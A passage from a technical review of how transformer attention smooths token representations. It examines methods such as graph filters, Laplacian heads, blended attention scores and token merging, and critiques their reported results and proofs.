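This is exact for the shared component but can be far off for differences between tokens. With an eigenvalue of 0.4 and K = 5, the true fifth power is 0.01, but the approximation gives 0.4 + 4 × (0.16 − 0.4) = −0.56. The true power would add almost none of the difference, whereas the approximation subtracts more than half of it. The paper bounds the approximation error by 2√n K, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. By the same measure, A^K is never larger than √n, so replacing it with zero would also satisfy the bound. It is therefore safer to read the method as a learned combination of I, A and A² than as an approximation of K steps of attention.

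The filter raised DeiT-S's accuracy to 81.1% with 12 layers and 81.5% with 24, gains of 1.3 and 1.0 points, so the shallower model again gained more. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, the average score of three BERT-style models rose by about one point. The researchers chose the filter's settings separately for each task and kept the other settings fixed, which may explain part of that gain. GPT-2's average perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, fell only slightly, from 18.81 to 18.76.

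Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ParaFormer*, apply a similar idea to graph data. Their attention module returns

γ₀V + γ₁AV + γ₂A²V + … + γ_K A^K V

where V holds the value vectors and training sets the weights γ. A component with eigenvalue λ thus passes with the factor γ₀ + γ₁λ + … + γ_K λ^K. To avoid computing large matrix powers, they approximate A by the product of two thin matrices, which makes the cost proportional to the number of nodes. They argue that once high powers of A have made the nodes alike, those terms no longer help to classify them, and training will push their weights to zero. In a model with K = 15, the learned weights were indeed small for high powers, and some were negative.

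Yuan and colleagues also present evidence that smoothing does harm. They trained ordinary transformers with one to five layers on two graph datasets and found that accuracy was strongly correlated with the distance between node vectors. But deeper models are also harder to train, which could affect both.

It is hard to tell how much their own module improves accuracy, because the final node vectors blend its output with the output of a small graph neural network. The table gives classification accuracy for each part alone and for the best blend they tested.

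| Dataset | Attention module alone | Graph network alone | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.4% | 87.6% | 88.7% |
| PubMed | 88.3% | 89.6% | 90.3% |
| Chameleon | 27.6% | 43.0% | 45.9% |

The graph network alone came within three points of the full model on all three datasets. Replacing the multi-power module with ordinary attention lowered the score on Chameleon by about one point, which is less than the full model's standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs. On Deezer, a social network with 28,281 users, the same replacement lowered the score by 2.3 points, against a standard deviation of 0.9, so the extra powers probably help there.

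### Large gains in two-layer models

Any matrix A can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, the columns of U are at right angles to each other, and so are the columns of V. AGF, a method from Wi and colleagues (2025), uses small learned maps to produce these three factors directly from the tokens, without computing an attention matrix. It then passes the singular values through a polynomial with learned coefficients, and negative coefficients let it subtract some parts of the signal. Each token gets its own set of singular values, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

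The factors are not a true singular value decomposition, which requires orthogonal columns. Wi and colleagues produce U and V with a softmax, so all entries are positive and no two columns can be orthogonal. A penalty during training only pushes the columns closer to orthogonal.

In a 12-layer DeiT-S, AGF reduced the average cosine similarity in the deepest layers from nearly 0.9 to nearly 0.5, but accuracy rose only from 79.8% to 80.3%. The graph filter's accuracy gain was more than twice as large. If similarity had been the main obstacle, such a large reduction should have raised accuracy more.

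AGF did much better in two-layer models that classify time series, raising average accuracy over ten datasets from 71.9% to 75.1%. Smoothing can't accumulate much over two layers, so the gain more likely comes from flexibility within each layer. Tuning may also matter. On a gesture-recognition dataset, AGF scored between 84.1% and 89.4% depending on the degree of the polynomial, compared with 85.6% for the ordinary transformer. The main reported result uses the best degree.

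Shin and colleagues also used two layers in BSARec, their model for product recommendations. It blends ordinary attention with a fixed filter over the order of purchases:

α(LFC[X] + β HFC[X]) + (1 − α)AX

LFC keeps the lowest few frequencies of the sequence and HFC keeps the rest. Training determines β, while the researchers choose α and the number of low frequencies for each dataset. The Fourier transform treats the sequence as a ring, so the latest purchase counts as a neighbour of the earliest.

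The table shows how often the customer's actual next purchase was among the model's top 20 suggestions, for two categories of Amazon products.

| Model | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec, an earlier attention model | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| BSARec with attention only | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| BSARec with the filter only | 13.4% | 14.0% |
| Complete BSARec | 13.7% | 14.4% |

BSARec keeps about four fifths of its improvement over SASRec when it uses only attention. Shin and colleagues say that this version differs from SASRec in its training loss, so the loss probably matters far more than the filter. The filter still adds about one point. But β was larger in the first layer than in the second, and one would expect the opposite if the filter mainly repaired smoothing built up in earlier layers.

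### Remembering earlier attention scores

*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes a design that interferes with the feedback that makes attention smooth faster as tokens become alike. It derives the design from Hopfield networks, which are models of memory. Each layer blends its own scores with those of earlier layers before applying the softmax:

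S_l = α′S_(l−1) + (1 − α′)Q_l K_lᵀ / √d_k

Q_l and K_l hold the queries and keys of layer l, and d_k is the dimension of each query and key. The attention matrix is the softmax of S_l, so each layer still averages. But early differences between the tokens continue to influence the attention weights after the tokens have become more alike.

The table shows the effect in the three-token example with values 0, 1 and 2 and all weights equal to 1. Each entry is the largest value minus the smallest. The last column uses α′ = 0.5, with the first layer's scores as the starting memory.

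| Passes | First matrix reused | Scores recomputed | Scores blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.073 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.000067 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 0.00000000000005 | 0.0034 |

With blending, the tokens collapse far more slowly than with ordinary recomputed attention. They still become equal, and faster than with a fixed matrix, because the weight of the early scores halves at every layer. The second pass leaves 26% of the gap that remained before it, the third leaves 16%, and the fourth leaves 9%.

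The paper's theorem replaces the cubic bound of Dong and colleagues with one that also contains a term proportional to the differences. The paper concludes that the design avoids exponential decay, but this does not follow, because multiplying the differences by a constant below 1 in every layer is exponential decay. A looser upper bound also cannot show that the differences last longer.

The researchers then trained small vision transformers without residual connections around attention on CIFAR100, which has 100 classes.

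| Layers | Ordinary attention | Blended scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 56.9% |
| 4 | 32.3% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 17.2% | 49.9% |
| 12 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Ordinary attention does best with two layers and blended attention with four, which supports the idea that blending makes more depth usable. With 12 layers, both models perform at chance. Blended attention is already nine points ahead with a single layer, which involves no repeated averaging, so part of its advantage must come from something else.

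The new design gave mixed results in models with residual connections. Perplexity fell from 22.9 to 20.7 in GPT-2 Small and from 20.9 to 19.6 in GPT-2 Medium, where the peak at a cosine similarity of 1 also disappeared. On CIFAR100, however, the smallest vision transformer scored 73.1% with ordinary attention and at most 72.6% with the new design. These models also weight the residual path by α and the attention output by 1 − α, so the results reflect both changes.

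### Laplacian heads

Except for the blended scores, these designs let a layer subtract an average as well as add one. This could raise accuracy even if the tokens don't become more distinct. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, use a simpler form of subtraction and find that the tokens become more alike.

Models with Laplacian heads replace A with I − A in some of their heads. A Laplacian head returns each token's own value vector minus the average an ordinary head would return. The name comes from the graph Laplacian, a matrix that measures how far each node is from the average of its neighbours. The change adds no parameters and is a special case of the graph filter described above, with w₀ = 1, w₁ = −1 and w_K = 0.

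Although I − A is a high-pass filter, its effect on the tokens depends on the value-output matrix H. With a residual connection, one head and no normalization, a component with eigenvalues λ_A and λ_H grows by the factor

1 + λ_H(1 − λ_A)

The factor is always 1 for the shared component, where λ_A = 1. If λ_A is 0.4, the factor for the differences is 1.3 when λ_H is 0.5 and 0.7 when λ_H is −0.5. A Laplacian head therefore smooths tokens when its value weight is negative, the opposite of the rule for ordinary heads. At λ_H = −1, the factor equals λ_A, and the layer replaces every token with its weighted average despite the residual connection. An ordinary head with a positive H only approaches this amount of smoothing as H grows without limit.

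Zhang and Papyan describe smoothing with negative weights as heat flow, in which each point's temperature moves towards that of its neighbours. Ordinary heads can set the mean of a sequence, while Laplacian heads control the spread around it. This separation is not strict, because both A and I − A can convert differences between tokens into a change of the mean.

They trained a 12-layer vision transformer, ViT-B, varying how many of the 12 heads in each layer were Laplacian. The scores are averages over three runs.

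| Laplacian heads per layer | CIFAR100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1% | 81.5% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 82.7% |
| 6 | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| 12 | 77.0% | 82.3% |

In GPT-2-style language models, prediction error was lowest when all heads were Laplacian. It fell by 0.4% in the model with 135 million parameters, 0.7% with 477 million and 0.9% with 1.45 billion. The larger improvements in larger models are encouraging, but the three models were also trained on different amounts of text.

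In the image models with Laplacian heads, token vectors became more alike. Cosine similarity between patches of the same image rose steeply with depth, and rose more in models with more Laplacian heads, while in the ordinary ViT-B it stayed low throughout. Zhang and Papyan also divided the variance of the final token vectors into variation between classes, between images of the same class, and between patches of the same image. In models with more Laplacian heads, patches of the same image accounted for a much smaller share of the variance, and classes for a larger share.

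Accuracy did not always rise with smoothing. On ImageNet, three Laplacian heads per layer gave slightly better accuracy than twelve, although twelve smoothed more. The experiments show that a model can smooth strongly and still gain accuracy, but not that smoothing causes the gain. Laplacian heads also give each token direct access to its own value vector, which ordinary heads do only when a token attends to itself, and this could also help.

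### Removing noise and mixing classes

Zhang and Papyan draw on a distinction that Xinyi Wu and three colleagues made for graph neural networks in 2023. Averaging items of the same class reduces noise, but averaging items that the network should tell apart mixes their classes. Smoothing is harmful only when the second effect outweighs the first.

Suppose the tokens form two equally large classes with means of 1 and −1. At each pass, a token's new value is a weighted average of its old value (50%), the mean of its own class (45%) and the mean of the other class (5%). Each pass then halves the differences within a class and multiplies the distance between the class means by 0.9.

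| Passes | Distance between class means | Typical distance of a token from its class mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.000001 |

The first five passes remove 97% of the noise (the variation within each class) and shrink the distance between classes to 59% of its original size. The next fifteen have almost no noise left to remove, but they shrink the distance between classes to 12% of its original size.

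In image classification, attention combines only patches that share a label, so averaging can blur useful detail but cannot mix the classes the model has to separate. This may be why patches in Zhang and Papyan's classifiers can become so alike without lowering accuracy.

Segmentation is different because the model has to label each part of a picture separately. Zhang and Papyan trained smaller vision transformers with DINO, a method that needs no labels, and then fitted simple classifiers to their token vectors. The segmentation score, which measures overlap with the correct regions, was 30.3 with no Laplacian heads, 32.1 with three of the six, and 30.0 with all six. Accuracy on whole images still improved with all six, from 72.1% to 72.9%. Segmentation scores varied by up to about one point between runs, so the drop from 32.1 to 30.0 is only moderately strong evidence that a task with many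 answers per image tolerates less smoothing.

In the language models, tokens that precede the same next word became easier to separate from the rest, so the tokens did not all collapse together. Each text's token vectors also occupied fewer directions. The average similarity over all tokens would not show this selectivity because it does not distinguish useful mixing from harmful mixing.

Park and Kim (2022) argue that attention averages image features somewhat like an ensemble averages several noisy estimates, and that this makes training more stable and helps models generalize. They also observe that attention weakens fine detail, but given these benefits they do not consider it a defect.

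### Merging tokens that add little

A model can save computation by merging tokens that carry little information of their own. Lee and colleagues (2025) do this in vision transformers while trying to preserve the tokens that contribute most to the differences between token representations.

They subtract the uniform average from each attention matrix, as AttnScale does, and then average each column over all rows and heads. They treat tokens with high column averages as high-frequency and keep them. Subtracting 1/n from every weight does not change the columns' ranking, so the method keeps the tokens that receive the most attention.

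The method averages the other tokens into one new token. In an early layer, it instead makes four, one for each quarter of the image. In the standard setting, it cuts the number of tokens by 30% at each of three layers, leaving about a third. It also rescales the attention matrix with learned factors, much as AttnScale does, to slow further smoothing.

Lee and colleagues justify the selection with a proposition that removing or merging tokens can never increase the differences between tokens after the next attention step. This is not true in general. If all tokens attend almost entirely to one sink token, their outputs are nearly identical. Removing the sink can leave each token attending mainly to itself, so the outputs differ more.

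The selection still seems to identify useful tokens. When the researchers discarded the high-frequency tokens and kept only the merged ones, accuracy dropped to nearly 20% during fine-tuning. Noise in the high-frequency tokens also lowered accuracy more than noise in the others.

After 30 more epochs of training with the original model as a teacher, the reduced DeiT-S matched the original's 79.8% accuracy with 3.0 billion multiply-add operations per image instead of 4.6 billion. Two earlier reduction methods, EViT and ToMe, reached 79.5% with about as many operations as the reduced model. A smaller loss of token differences may explain this advantage, but the learned rescaling and the choice of tokens changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

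How the reduced models compare with the full model depends on whether the full model also received extra training. Lee and colleagues report fine-tuning the full baseline for 30 epochs only for models pretrained without labels. Among those models, the reduced versions scored lower than the full ones.

| Model | All tokens | Reduced tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| ViT-S | 78.8% | 79.0% |
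| ViT-B, trained first with DINO | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| ViT-B, trained first to reconstruct images | 83.7% | 83.2% |
| ViT-L, trained first to reconstruct images | 86.0% | 85.7% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the training methods, which they say leave less smoothing to repair. The baselines' extra fine-tuning is an equally plausible reason. Either way, the models lost at most half a point while using about a third less computation, so most of the merged tokens added little to the final classification.
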